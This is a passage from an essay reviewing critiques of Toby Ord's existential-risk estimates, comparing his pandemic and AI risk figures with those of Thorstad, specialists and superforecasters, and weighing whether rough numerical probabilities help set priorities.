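Ord describes accidents at laboratories that study dangerous germs, but an escaped germ on the scale of the 1918 influenza would not end humanity. A US government report on research that makes germs more dangerous modelled at most 80 million deaths. Ord also cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists. In reply, Thorstad cites an expert who judged that, as far as anyone knows, the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

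Thorstad makes a similar objection to Ord's much smaller figure for natural pandemics. Ord accepts that extinction is unlikely and that most of the risk comes from a permanent collapse, but Thorstad says Ord gives no real argument that a pandemic would cause one.

A reader fairly replies that past programmes are a poor guide to what amateurs could do with the biology of 2085, so Thorstad has not shown that the true risk is low. But this is no reason to prefer Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 to 1 in 300 or 1 in 30,000. The specialists Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie consider extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% is more than 300 times lower than Ord's. Ord's broader definition, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, may explain part of that gap. It could explain most of the gap only if he thought permanent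 collapse far more likely than extinction.

The superforecasters' exact answers on climate change also suggest that the risk of extinction is lower than 1 in 1,000, Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. They cannot show that his figure is too high, because they leave out collapses from which nobody recovers.

### Whether rough numbers are better than none

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. The wide spread of expert estimates gives this argument some force. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

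The main defence of numerical estimates is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. A government that spends heavily on asteroid detection and almost nothing on laboratory safety has made a judgement about the two risks, and nobody can challenge it until someone writes it down. MichaelA adds that published figures help readers see exactly where they disagree with Ord. *Critical Review of The Precipice* quotes Ord's argument that risks vary so much in size that it is extremely important to work on the right ones. A rough estimate can help identify them if one risk is 100 times larger than another, but not if the two differ by a factor of two.

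Tournament participants also divided imaginary budgets among the risks. Specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, but both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. In the final survey, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war when dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, so their priorities depended on existing spending as well as on the probabilities.
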